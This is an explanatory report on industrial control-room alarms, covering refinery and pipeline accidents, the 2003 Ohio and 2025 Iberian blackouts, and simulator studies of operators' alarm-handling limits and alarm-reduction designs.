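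Three shifts of Enbridge operators had discussed the alarms at length and explained them away, but the public heard a simpler version. Michigan Public's *Enbridge employees compared to 'Keystone Cops' in 2010 Kalamazoo River oil spill* (2012) reported that the shifts had "ignored numerous alarms", which is a different failure and calls for a different remedy. Its headline came from a remark by the NTSB's chair, Debbie Hersman, about the bungling policemen of silent films, and focused on the operators, as headlines had after Three Mile Island.

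### What the three have in common

| | Milford Haven | Toledo | Marshall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 275 in 11 minutes | 3,712 in 12 hours | At least 11 in about five minutes, then more at each restart |
| Where the liquid went | Into a vessel with a closed outlet, then the flare line | Into a tower with a closed outlet, then the fuel gas system | Into a wetland |
| What staff believed | The outlet was open | The drum held mostly water | The pipe held a bubble of vapour |
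| A misleading signal | A valve shown as open | A level reading stuck at 67% | A leak alarm that cleared by itself |

In each case liquid was going in somewhere and not coming out where it should, so comparing the two flows would have revealed the fault. The displays at Milford Haven didn't show this comparison. At Toledo, the operators would have had to work it out from a valve that the previous shift had closed and a bypass that was still open, while alarms kept arriving. At Marshall, software made the comparison and raised the correct alarm several times, but the staff decided that the software was wrong. A better display might have helped at the refineries but probably not on the pipeline, unless the staff had also had reason to trust it.

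Marshall also shows that a shorter alarm list doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. The staff had one plausible theory, column separation, and experience supported it because leak alarms during starts and stops had usually turned out to be harmless. The night shift settled on the same theory after the handover, although the night operator and one of the shift leaders told investigators that nobody had mentioned the first evening's leak alarm to them. This points to shared training and habits more than to one person's stubbornness, though the two specialists may have discussed the theory at the handover.

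At all three sites, people also kept a troubled process running when stopping it would have been safer. The Milford Haven operators tried to save the last running unit, the Toledo managers decided against a shutdown, and Enbridge restarted its pipeline twice. The disruption from a shutdown is obvious immediately, while the danger of continuing is unclear until someone diagnoses the problem. An operator who has lost track of the process will struggle to compare the two. A fixed rule such as Enbridge's ten-minute limit makes that comparison unnecessary, but only if staff follow it.

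### What accident reports can and cannot prove

Reports like these are good evidence that a particular kind of failure can happen. Toledo's records put the drum's alarm at 6:10 and the radio call at 6:16, which is enough to refute the assumption that an operator will always respond to a high-level alarm within a minute or two. The Marshall transcripts show how a group talked itself into dismissing a correct alarm.

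These three investigations are poor evidence of how often alarm floods contribute to accidents. The CSB investigates releases that kill or seriously injure someone or do substantial damage, so it has no reason to study a flood that operators handled well. Such floods may be common. At the Chinese power station unit described earlier, the alarm rate never dropped below the flood threshold in a month, so any accident there that month would have happened during a flood, whether or not the alarms contributed to it. To measure how much floods raise the risk of an accident, researchers would need to compare accident rates for hours with and without floods.

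The 2019 overflow at Toledo is a useful exception because operators on the same site caught nearly the same fault in time. With only one success and one failure to compare, it is unclear whether the alarms, the people on shift, the state of the other units or luck made the difference.

Hindsight also makes it harder to judge the operators fairly. Investigators know which of the 3,712 alarms mattered and can connect the 6:10 alarm to the valve an operator had opened about half an hour earlier, but the operators saw that alarm among dozens of others. A reader who knows that Line 6B had ruptured will also find the night shift's persistence baffling. The NTSB partly allowed for this. It thought it natural that staff who rarely saw ruptures and often saw harmless leak alarms would assume this one was harmless too.

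It is even harder to say whether fewer alarms would have prevented the accidents. CSB wrote only that less overloaded operators "might have" found the source of the naphtha and stopped it. If the Toledo operator had had a quiet screen and called the outside crew at 6:10, the crew would probably have started draining the drum six minutes earlier, with the valve still open and more naphtha coming. Draining was the usual response to a high level, and no procedure required operators to look for the source first. To save the two workers, someone had to realize that the open valve was filling the drum. A calmer control room would have made that easier, but an interlock on the tower would have closed the valve without anyone having to work it out.

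At Milford Haven, a shorter alarm list would not have corrected the false valve reading, but it would have given the operators more time to doubt it. Alarm floods therefore plausibly contributed to the accidents at both refineries, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the faulty instruments, the missing protection and the decision to keep running. Separating them would require an experiment in which comparable crews faced the same fault with different alarm systems.

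## What happened when grid operators were warned too late or not at all?

Too few alarms can be as harmful as too many. In Ohio in 2003, a grid company's alarm software stopped working, and its operators didn't suspect this for more than 90 minutes. They had an hour to act but didn't know they needed to. In Spain in 2025, power plants began to disconnect while the voltage on the main grid was still within its permitted range, and the last stage of the failure took less than half a minute. About 50 million people lost power each time.

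### Ohio, 14 August 2003

FirstEnergy ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron. Its operators relied on an energy management system, a set of programs that collects readings from substations, displays them and raises alarms. At 14:14 the program that processed alarms got stuck in an endless loop. The operators could still call up other displays, but no new alarms appeared.

The main source for what followed is *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, in which NERC, the North American grid standards body, published its conclusions in 2004. A joint US-Canadian government task force also investigated, and it documented the telephone calls.

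| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a generating unit near Cleveland, trips. |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stops. |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring grid company phones about a line that has briefly tripped. |
| 14:54 | A second server fails. Support staff restart the system. |
| 15:05 | The Chamberlin–Harding line touches a tree and trips. |
| 15:19 | The neighbour phones again. |
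| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line touches a tree and trips. |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line touches a tree and trips. |
| About 15:45 | Operators begin to suspect that the alarms have failed. |
| 16:05:57 | The overloaded Sammis–Star line trips, and the cascade spreads beyond Ohio. |

FirstEnergy had no program to check whether the alarm software was running. Its computer support staff learned of a problem only at 14:54 and thought it was limited to the servers. They restarted the servers without telling the operators or fully testing the alarms afterwards. NERC found that a full test could have revealed the fault as early as 15:08, three minutes after the first line tripped and 24 minutes before the second.

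The operators did get warnings by telephone. American Electric Power called first because the Star–South Canton line, which it shared with FirstEnergy, had tripped and reconnected itself at 14:27. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for this and said they saw no problem. American Electric Power called back at 15:19, after confirming at the substation that the protection had operated, and got the same answer. At 15:36 MISO, the organisation that coordinated reliability across much of the Midwest, called about the overload that would follow if the Hanna–Juniper line failed. The caller didn't know that the line had failed four minutes earlier.

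The operators treated the lack of an alarm as evidence against what the callers told them, which would have been reasonable if the alarm software had been working. NERC thought the operators would have been more receptive to their neighbours if they had known the alarms were down.

### How long can a control room be silent?

NERC also faulted the operators for not noticing that the alarms had stopped. On a typical day they would have received scores of routine alarms in those 90 minutes. Suppose they would have received 45, or one every two minutes on average. If alarms arrive independently, the chance of getting none for *t* minutes is e^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the average gap in minutes. The chance of getting none for ten minutes would then be less than 1%, so the operators had reason to be suspicious by about 14:24.

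Real alarms come in clusters, so long gaps are more common than this formula implies. People are also better at noticing a new signal than a missing one, especially when they have other work. Still, 90 minutes is a long time, and the criticism seems fair, though limited.

Reducing routine alarms makes a separate check on the alarm software more necessary, because silence becomes weaker evidence that the software has failed. If operators receive an average of one alarm every ten minutes, the usual target in process plants, the same arithmetic gives a 37% chance that any ten minutes will pass without one. Silence would have to last 50 minutes to be as suspicious as ten minutes was at FirstEnergy.

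### What the investigators blamed

NERC attributed the blackout to the decisions behind "inanimate events", such as a failed program or a tree touching a line, rather than to the events themselves. It identified nine causes. Five concerned FirstEnergy's lack of awareness of its own grid: no check on the alarm software, support staff who did not report the software's failure, the incomplete test, no alternative overview of the grid, and no regular calculation of what the next failure would do. The sixth was FirstEnergy's neglect of tree-trimming. The other three concerned MISO and the neighbouring regional coordinator, PJM.

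NERC does not blame the operators at the desk in any of the nine headings, but in explaining the second cause it calls them "complicit" for not recognising the failure. It also found communication in the control room confusing and hectic, but classed this as a contributing factor because better communication alone would not have prevented the blackout.

The trees mattered at least as much as the software. Lines sag as they heat up, and FirstEnergy had let trees grow into the clearance beneath them. All three lines that touched trees were carrying less than their emergency rating. The weather was calm, and NERC considered it extremely unlikely that three such lines would fail so close together by chance. Effective trimming would have prevented this sequence, but it might not have made the area safe, because the local grid was short of voltage support and could have collapsed if the Perry nuclear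 plant had also tripped.

NERC counted something as a cause only if it was necessary for the blackout and all the causes together were sufficient. This test helps separate causes from general complaints, but it cannot rank the causes. It also depends on judgements about what people would have done with better information, and NERC often wrote only that they "could have" acted. NERC listed its own weak enforcement among the deficiencies. Its standards were voluntary in 2003, so it could not fine FirstEnergy for violating them. Congress made such standards enforceable in 2005.

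### Would working alarms have been enough?

With working alarms, the operators would have known at 15:05 that the Chamberlin–Harding line was out, 27 minutes before the next line failed and an hour before the cascade spread. NERC suggests they could have considered reconnecting Chamberlin–Harding by hand as the other lines failed, although the tree would still have been there.

An alarm for a tripped line reports a loss that has already occurred. To know whether the grid can survive another loss, operators need *contingency analysis*, which simulates the loss of each major line or power station in turn and checks whether the rest would be overloaded. FirstEnergy had no effective program to run this analysis automatically, and its operators did not usually run it by hand. After 15:05, the analysis would have shown that losing the Perry plant would push at least one line past its emergency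 rating.

The regional coordinators, MISO and PJM, should have provided a second check. MISO was monitoring FirstEnergy's lines with a tool that used out-of-date information about outages. Its better tool, which estimated the state of the whole network from live readings, was still in development and had not worked properly since early that afternoon. With correct data, MISO could have seen by 15:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line. PJM noticed a possible overload on Sammis–Star at 15:48, about 18 minutes before that line tripped, but the two coordinators had no effective procedure for handling problems near their shared boundary.

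Even if the operators had diagnosed the problem correctly, they would have faced a hard decision. The task force estimated that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line tripped could have averted the wider blackout. The operators would have had to black out many customers on purpose, based on a calculation, while most of the grid looked normal. Staff at Toledo and Marshall put off shutdowns that affected far fewer people.

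Working alarms would therefore have given the operators a real chance, probably their best one, but no guarantee. The operators also needed a way to predict the effects of the next loss and the willingness to disconnect customers before it happened.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by voltage that was too high. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains the physics for non-specialists. Coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid repeatedly take in energy and give it back, an exchange engineers call *reactive power*. It does no useful work, but coils lower the voltage and capacitors raise it.

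A transmission line behaves mainly like a coil when it carries a lot of power and mainly like a capacitor when it carries little, so voltage tends to rise when lines become lightly loaded. Grid companies can lower it by connecting *shunt reactors*, which are large coils. Suitable power plants can also adjust their reactive power continuously, but they have to be nearby because reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances.

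Wind and solar plants produced about 70% of Spain's electricity on the day of the April 2025 blackout, much of it in the south-west. Under Spanish rules, they absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Only ten conventional plants were providing continuous voltage control, and few of them were in the south-west. A unit in Andalusia had gone out of service the evening before. Gouverneur (2025) recounts in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that the grid company, Red Eléctrica, replaced the unit overnight but decided in the morning that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

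At 12:03 the voltage, frequency and power flows began to swing back and forth about every 1.6 seconds. The swings lasted about five minutes and came from power electronics in southern Spain. A second episode began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. This time generators across Iberia swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds, a pattern grid companies already knew. Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed procedure to reduce the swings, and most of the steps they took raised the voltage.

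| Remedy | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect ten transmission lines | Strengthen the network | Each line carried less, so voltage rose. |
| Reduce exports to France | Ease the flow between the two regions | Lines across Spain carried less, so voltage rose. |
| Disconnect some shunt reactors | Correct low voltage during the swings | Fewer coils remained to hold voltage down later. |
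| Fix the flow on the direct-current link to France | Stop the flow from varying with the swings | Spain kept exporting on this link as it lost power plants. |

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid companies, reports that the remedies calmed the swings. EPRI, the US power research institute, viewed them less favourably because it estimated that damping was close to zero in the periods it examined. The swings had stopped by 12:22, and ten minutes later the voltage was below 420 kilovolts, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

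### Eighty-four seconds

Then the voltage began to rise. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and because their reactive power was tied to their output, they also absorbed less reactive power. Small wind and solar plants also reduced output or disconnected. Some of these were rooftop systems that neither the grid company nor the local distributors could monitor individually.

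| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage begins to rise at many points on the grid. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, removing another 727 megawatts. |
| 12:33:17–18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces trip, removing about 928 megawatts. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
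| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the collapse is complete. |

Each trip removed a plant that had been absorbing reactive power and reduced the flow on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which tripped more plants. Automatic protection disconnected customers as intended, but it was designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the frequency, and could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. More inertia, the spinning mass that slows changes in frequency, would not have saved the connection to Europe either, according to the final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*. Some areas of Spain had no power for up to 16 hours.

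### Too little room for an alarm

Spain allowed the voltage on its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service, so at the top of the permitted range the margin was zero for some plants and five kilovolts for others. Portugal uses an upper limit of 420 kilovolts, which the European panel recommends for Spain. That limit would have left a margin of 15 or 20 kilovolts.

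Some plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed. When the transformer near Granada tripped, the voltage on its 400-kilovolt side was only 417.9 kilovolts. According to EPRI, rapid changes on the main grid caused excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side of such connections, where the protection acted. Before the second trip, the last readings the control system received from the Badajoz substations were between 429.9 and 434.0 kilovolts.

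An alarm set at Spain's legal limit would therefore have given no warning of the first trip and, on those readings, none of the second. An alarm at 420 kilovolts might have sounded a little sooner, but the voltage was below that level at 12:32, so operators could have gained little more than a minute. The legal limit was a poor guide to danger because it didn't match the point at which plants would disconnect.

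The voltage also stayed above 1.1 times its nominal value for only 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced by gruizlegal (2026) in *Informe final sobre el apagón*. The European scheme for classifying grid incidents requires more than 30 seconds, so the overvoltage in Spain did not formally count as a voltage violation.

### Why the reactors stayed disconnected

At 12:32 Spain had about 58% of its shunt-reactor capacity connected. Operators had been connecting reactors, and ENTSO-E credits this with helping to stabilise the voltage until then. But reactors in Spain had no automatic switching, so an operator had to notice the rise, choose a reactor and give the command. The voltage rose too fast for operators to connect the rest this way.

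With hindsight, the operators should have connected more reactors between 12:22 and 12:32, but the choice was less obvious at the time. They had disconnected some reactors because voltages dropped during the swings. If they had connected all of them and the swings had returned, the voltage might have fallen too low. Readings at 12:30 were within limits, so the operators had no strong reason to hurry.

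Red Eléctrica argues that reactors were the wrong tool because they switch on and off in fixed steps, while a suitable power plant can adjust continuously. Red Eléctrica (2025) maintained that its reactors had worked correctly and could not make up for plants that failed to control voltage. That is a fair point about the last seconds, but the panel's simulations, as Power Magazine reports them, showed that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Reactors connected earlier would have contributed to such a reserve. The panel recommends automatic switching.

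In slides, Bialek (2026) rejects the idea that the rise came as a surprise. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, engineers at Comillas university in Madrid, found earlier signs of voltage instability, both before 28 April and from 9:00 that morning. In its own report, *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de Abril* (2025), Red Eléctrica describes an earlier disconnection at two railway substations in Zaragoza province while the main grid's voltage was within range, and calls it a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere. The company thought the owner of the substations had probably adjusted its transformers too slowly, but the episode was also a warning that equipment connected to the main grid could be unsafe even when the grid's voltage reading was normal.

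### Who was responsible in Spain?

The Spanish government published its findings first. In June 2025, Giorgi (2025) reported in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* that the government's committee had found too little capacity to control voltage, planning failures, and plants that disconnected too early. The first two findings reflected badly on Red Eléctrica, which had chosen the mix of plants for the day. Red Eléctrica (2025) blamed plants that had tripped wrongly or had not controlled voltage as the rules required.

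According to Strategic Energy's *The blackout could have been prevented* (2025), a study commissioned by aelēc, the large electricity companies' association, called the blackout avoidable and attributed it to insufficient voltage reserves and poor management by the grid company, Red Eléctrica.

Each side could find support in the final report of March 2026. The panel found that several large conventional plants had delivered the required reactive power less than 75% of the time, and that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid. It also listed the manually operated reactors and the narrow voltage margin. The rules also contributed because they kept renewable plants from responding to voltage and imposed no financial penalty on conventional plants that missed the reactive power requirement.

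On the day the panel's report was published, Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that it showed no cause attributable to the company. The company could fairly point out that its choice of plants for the day of the blackout was not among the causes the panel listed. But its broader claim goes too far, because the panel had said it did not intend to assign liability or responsibility, so the report cannot settle whether the company was responsible.

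Missing evidence may also make it harder to assign blame. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some generating units had tripped, because their owners said they had no fault records. Some clocks were also too poorly synchronised to determine the exact order of events.

Spain's energy regulator, the CNMC, is now deciding on penalties for the blackout. In October 2026 it expected to close about fifty cases by March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated its first proposed fines by 3 December. These are for minor breaches, for which Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas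 por el apagón* (2026) gives a maximum of €600,000. Only three cases involve very serious allegations, and the regulator has yet to decide them. They are against Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, the electricity company Iberdrola, and a third company, ANAT. A separate inquiry into a possible cyberattack had closed by April 2026, according to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* (2026).

In November 2026 the regulator also cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for running the grid in 2025 by 84%. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) attributes the cut to poor forecasts and a sharp rise in the use of gas plants to stabilise the system. Gas plants can supply the continuous voltage control that was scarce on 28 April. A grid company can therefore lose money for taking precautions and can also be fined for taking too few.

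These arguments are almost entirely between companies and public authorities, and control-room operators hardly appear in them. That fits Elish's account of when operators attract blame. No operator in Spain made an obvious final mistake, because the final steps were automatic.

### Time available and time needed

An operator can stop a failure only if there is enough time to notice it, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. Operators did not have enough time in either of the two blackouts, but for different reasons.

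| | Ohio, 2003 | Spain, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First major trip in the final sequence | 15:05 | 12:32:57 |
| Point after which stopping the cascade was difficult or impossible | 16:05:57 | 12:33:19 |
| Time between them | About an hour | 22 seconds |
| What operators most needed to know | That lines had tripped | How close plants were to disconnecting |

The planning figure for process plants is about ten minutes per problem. A grid problem involving several companies may take longer, but an hour should be enough to attempt a response. About 40 minutes of that hour passed before FirstEnergy's operators suspected a problem with their alarms, leaving them about 20 minutes to work out which lines were out and decide what to do.

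In Spain, operators had 22 seconds, which was too short for a human decision. Even counting from the first rise in voltage at 12:32:00, they had only 79 seconds. A perfect alarm display might have let them see the collapse but not stop it, and an AI assistant that needed their approval would also have been too slow. Only automatic equipment could have responded at that stage.

The two blackouts differ less over a longer period. Once the Sammis–Star line had tripped in Ohio, the cascade was also too fast for operators to stop and was largely over by 16:13. Operators in Spain had time to act before the collapse. In the preceding half hour, they reconnected lines, cut exports, disconnected shunt reactors and called for another conventional plant, which could not start in time. Different decisions then, or a different choice of plants that morning, might have left the grid with enough reserve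 to survive.

The Spanish operators lacked a good measure of that reserve during that half hour. They could see that the voltage was within limits and that the swings had stopped, but not how many plants would disconnect if the voltage rose by another ten kilovolts. The panel recommends that control rooms display the available reactive reserve in real time. Such a display would have to prompt action well before the first plant trips, when the grid still looks healthy and intervening still seems expensive.

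## How many alarms can a person handle, and does better design help?

The operators in Ohio got no alarms and those at Toledo got thousands, but neither accident shows how many a person could have handled. Finding that out takes a controlled experiment, and researchers have run several in simulators. Most measured how quickly people responded, and fewer checked whether people had worked out what was wrong.

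### Where the limit of ten comes from

In 1999 EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, published guidance on how many alarms an operator can manage. Alarm consultant David Strobhar and Craig Harvey of Louisiana State University summarise it in Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* EEMUA considered fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset manageable and more than 20 "hard to cope with". In steady running, the goal was less than one alarm in ten minutes, though two were manageable and five would probably be too demanding.

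The American standard ISA-18.2 gives much the same values. Strobhar says in Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* that it essentially relied on the earlier numbers. If so, both documents rest on the same judgement, and their agreement adds little support for the values. Strobhar and Harvey wrote that their experiments, about a decade after the EEMUA guidance, were only beginning to provide a scientific basis for alarm limits.

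### Students and professionals on a pipeline simulator

The Center for Operator Performance, a consortium of plant owners and automation suppliers, paid for those experiments at Louisiana State University. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards for liquid pipeline control room* (Uhack, 2010) reports on the first. In it, 39 student volunteers each worked through ten scenarios on a pipeline simulator, with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 alarms per ten minutes. The screen listed the alarms in order of arrival in half the scenarios and grouped them by priority in the other half.

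Response times barely differed between one alarm and ten. At 20 they were significantly longer, though the increase was smaller with the grouped display, and the students answered urgent alarms faster by neglecting minor ones. The journal version of *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) recommends at most one alarm a minute and a grouped display. The limit is a cautious reading of the results, because the study tested no rate between ten and 20 and performance could have started to fall anywhere in that range.

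The students' test was also short, at ten minutes, and a third of their alarms were high priority, far more than in a well-designed control room. The follow-up therefore used working refinery and pipeline operators, hour-long scenarios and the recommended mix of priorities, with 5% of alarms at high priority. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (2011) gives the alarm rates as 15, 20, 25 and 30 in ten minutes.

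The professionals spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a queue began to form. Thirty alarms in ten minutes means one every 20 seconds, so an operator who needs 26 seconds for each will deal with about 23 and leave seven waiting. After an hour, the backlog would be about 40. At 15 alarms in ten minutes, an operator who needs 19 seconds for each would be busy with alarms for just under half the time.

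The professional operators met the lowest alarm rate only with the chronological list and the highest only with the grouped one, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the display from that of the rate. Grouping helped the professionals less than it had helped the students, although 80% of the professionals preferred it. Strobhar and Harvey suggest that grouping may matter only when many urgent alarms arrive together. The professionals saw one or two high-priority alarms when 30 alarms arrived in ten minutes, while the students had seen three or four when ten arrived in the same period.

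The professionals also completed part of the students' test. The two groups did about equally well at 10 alarms in ten minutes, but the professionals were about twice as fast at 20. A manager who judged operators only on days with few alarms would therefore miss most of the benefit of experience.

### Thirty simple alarms or three hard ones

Strobhar and Harvey conclude that the published limits are conservative, which seems right for the task they tested. But the operators in the simulator only had to answer alarms, and Strobhar and Harvey themselves say that a target alarm rate means little unless it states how much other work it assumes.

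The kind of alarm matters at least as much as the number. Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, contrasts an alarm for a stopped pump with one for a high tank level. The obvious response to the first is to restart the pump or start the spare. The second could have several causes, and an operator might manage only a few like it in an hour. In the magazine's view, people can keep up with ten alarms in ten minutes for short periods if the alarms are simple.

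The 19 seconds in the simulator is the time to answer an alarm whose response is known, and the ten minutes in process-plant guidance is the time allowed to work through a whole problem, so the two figures are compatible. An operator could answer every alarm in a flood within 30 seconds and still not know what started the flood.

Hunter, Henderson and Embrey (2015), in *Development of an alarm analysis process for use within the process industries*, make a related criticism of the software that plants use to count alarms, which is that an average rate shows how heavy the load is but not whether an operator can recognise a critical alarm, diagnose it and reach the right control in time. They propose checking each critical alarm against 35 statements about its design, which takes around 15 minutes per alarm. They are consultants and were developing a tool to do this, but their criticism of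 average rates is valid regardless of the tool.

The dispute over whether the limit should be ten or 30 alarms has little bearing on the worst floods. The busiest ten minutes at Toledo brought 281 alarms, more than nine times the rate at which professionals with no other duties began to fall behind. The dispute matters more for deciding how much equipment one person can supervise on an ordinary day.

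### Alarms in working control rooms

Alarm rates on ordinary days vary widely. Strobhar and Harvey cite a study of 37 operator desks with an average of 2.3 alarms in ten minutes and a median of 1.77. They also cite a British study that reported five. This was probably the survey of chemical and power plants that Bransby and Jenkinson (1998), in *Alarming performance*, carried out for HSE after the Milford Haven explosion. They found that poor alarm systems could cause operators to miss critical events and had contributed to several major accidents. The survey's full report concluded that the alarm problems at Milford Haven were widespread in industry and preventable, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The survey is good evidence of how common bad alarm systems were, but it can't show how much better the same operators would have done with good ones.

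A railway control room in London is at the low end of the range. Dadashi, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Alarm handling for health monitoring*, watched six operators who managed the electricity supply to the tracks. In 18 hours spread over two day shifts and two night shifts, 22 alarms sounded, about one every 50 minutes. The operators said this was typical, especially at night. The coal-fired unit in China had 119 alarms every ten minutes, more than 500 times that rate.

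The alarms were not easy to interpret, even though there were few of them. Half of the 22 were expected, because maintenance crews set them off while working on the track. The operators mostly used the telephone to confirm what the crew was doing when an alarm was expected, and checked the screens for a cause when it was not.

Mistaking an unexpected alarm for an expected one is dangerous. Operators told the researchers that they had at first attributed some unexpected alarms to engineering work in the same area. They caught the error in time, but said that a slower correction would have caused major problems. Staff at Marshall made a similar mistake.

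After each alarm, Dadashi and colleagues asked the operator how they had dealt with it. When several alarms arrived together, operators handled them in order of their likely effect on safety and train delays. To judge whether an alarm was real, they compared it with similar cases they remembered. If no past case matched completely, they guessed the rest, which the researchers call extrapolation, and then tried the remedies that had worked before. In one episode, an operator had three possible routes to a fault and had to test them by closing circuit breakers one at a time, because the software couldn't close several at once.

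Matching against memory is fast and usually works, but it biases operators towards familiar causes. Dadashi and colleagues therefore recommend showing operators the history of an alarm and of similar past faults. They found that alarms with too much information took about twice as long to handle as alarms with too little, but that comparison used only 11 alarms and relied on the operators' own judgement of what was too much. The operators also chose their strategies from a list they had already seen, which may have made their thinking look more orderly than it was.

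### When most alarms are false

Operators are often right to check an alarm before acting on it, even if doing so may look careless afterwards. A very accurate detector can still be wrong most of the times it sounds.

Suppose a leak detector catches 99% of leaks and wrongly sounds in 1% of normal checks, and that one check in 1,000 coincides with a real leak. In 100,000 checks there will be 100 leaks, and the detector will catch 99 of them. There will also be 99,900 normal checks, and 1% of those, or 999, will produce a false alarm. The operator hears 1,098 alarms, of which 99 are real:

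99 ÷ (99 + 999) = 9%.

The detector raises about ten false alarms for each real one, because normal conditions are so much more common than leaks. If leaks were a hundred times rarer, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

The next table shows what different improvements would achieve over the same 100,000 checks.

| Change | Real alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
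| None | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catch every leak | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Cut false alarms to 0.1% of normal checks | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Require a second, independent detector of the same quality to agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

Cutting false alarms greatly increases the operator's confidence, whereas catching the last 1% of leaks adds almost nothing to it. Engineers often set limits close to normal values instead, to avoid missing anything. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission points out that the extra false alarms make operators more sceptical, so the detector and the operator together can become slower to react to a real fault.

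The last row shows why operators look for a second reading. The odds are about ten to one against a leak after one alarm, but about ten to one in favour if an independent instrument also indicates one. The second source must be able to contradict the first, however, and the evidence for a vapour bubble at Marshall could not.

An operator can reasonably doubt a single alarm, but whether to act on it also depends on the cost of each possible mistake. If an alarm has a 9% chance of being real, an immediate shutdown is worthwhile when a missed leak would cost more than about ten times as much as a needless shutdown. That may not be true of a minor fault, but it almost certainly is for a large oil pipeline, since a few hours without pumping cost very little compared with a clean-up like the one at Marshall. Even if past false alarms gave the Enbridge staff good reason to doubt that there was a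 leak, they should have ruled one out before restarting the pumps.

### The Halden experiment

If too many alarms slow people down and false ones make them distrust alarms, removing useless alarms ought to help. The most careful test of this was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2000 study, which is also the source of the list of operators' five tasks. It was done at Halden, a research centre in Norway with a full nuclear control-room simulator.

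Twelve professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland took part as six crews of two, with one person running the reactor side and the other the turbine side. They had about ten years of control-room experience on average, and the simulator closely followed their own plant. After several days of training, each crew handled 16 disturbances of 30 to 45 minutes each, for a total of 96 trials. Half the disturbances were fairly simple, such as a turbine trip, and half were complex, such as a small leak of reactor coolant or a ruptured steam generator tube.

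The researchers varied three things. One was the display:

- *Tiles* gave each of about 1,400 alarms a fixed place across eight screens, like the lamp panels of older control rooms.
- The *mixed* display kept tiles for important alarms and put the rest in message lists.
- The *integrated* display combined message lists with alarm symbols on the diagrams of the plant.

They also varied how many alarms the software removed. At the lowest level it removed none. At the next it removed nuisance alarms, such as status messages, momentary blips and alarms from equipment that was switched off. This cut the number by about 50%. At the highest level it also removed redundant alarms, including a "high" alarm when a "very high" one was already on, and consequential alarms. That cut the total by about 75%.

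Finally, they varied what happened to the removed alarms. Under suppression, the alarms disappeared from the main displays, but operators could call them up. Under reprioritising, the alarms moved to a separate low-priority list that stayed in view but made no sound.

Testing every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers chose eight:

| Display | No alarms removed | Nuisance alarms removed | Nuisance and redundant alarms removed |
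|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | Tested | Suppressed | Not tested |
| Mixed | Tested | Suppressed; reprioritised | Suppressed; reprioritised |
| Integrated | Not tested | Suppressed | Not tested |

The measurements were unusually thorough. For each disturbance, the researchers compared five plant readings with the values that ideal handling would have produced, and an expert ticked off each crew's completed steps on a list prepared in advance. To test situation awareness, meaning the operators' grasp of events, the researchers froze the simulator three times during each trial, blanked the screens and asked the operators what had just happened, what the plant was doing and what it would do next. The operators also rated their workload during each pause.

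### What the operators liked, and how they performed

All 12 operators ranked the unreduced alarms last, and ten put the largest reduction first. Ten preferred suppression to the separate low-priority list, which they thought could distract them or be mistaken for the main one. Eight chose the mixed display. Across all 16 disturbances, the operators identified no important information that the software had removed.

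The crews' performance hardly changed. Every crew detected every disturbance and handled it effectively. The plant readings showed no significant effect of any alarm design. The expert's scores and the workload ratings showed a few effects, most of which depended on how complex the disturbance was. Effects on situation awareness depended on when in the trial the researchers measured it. The researchers used a lenient threshold, accepting results that chance would produce up to one time in ten, and they ran so many tests that they expected some positive results to be accidental.

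The researchers considered whether the experiment had hidden a real difference and decided that it had not. They thought the alarm systems were all good, the control room offered plenty of other information, and the operators adapted their methods to what they had. The operators' comments support this. When alarms piled up, many stopped reading the message list and used only the tiles. One stopped using the alarm system once the disturbance was clear and worked from the plant diagrams. Several mainly noticed the reduction in alarms after the disturbance was over.

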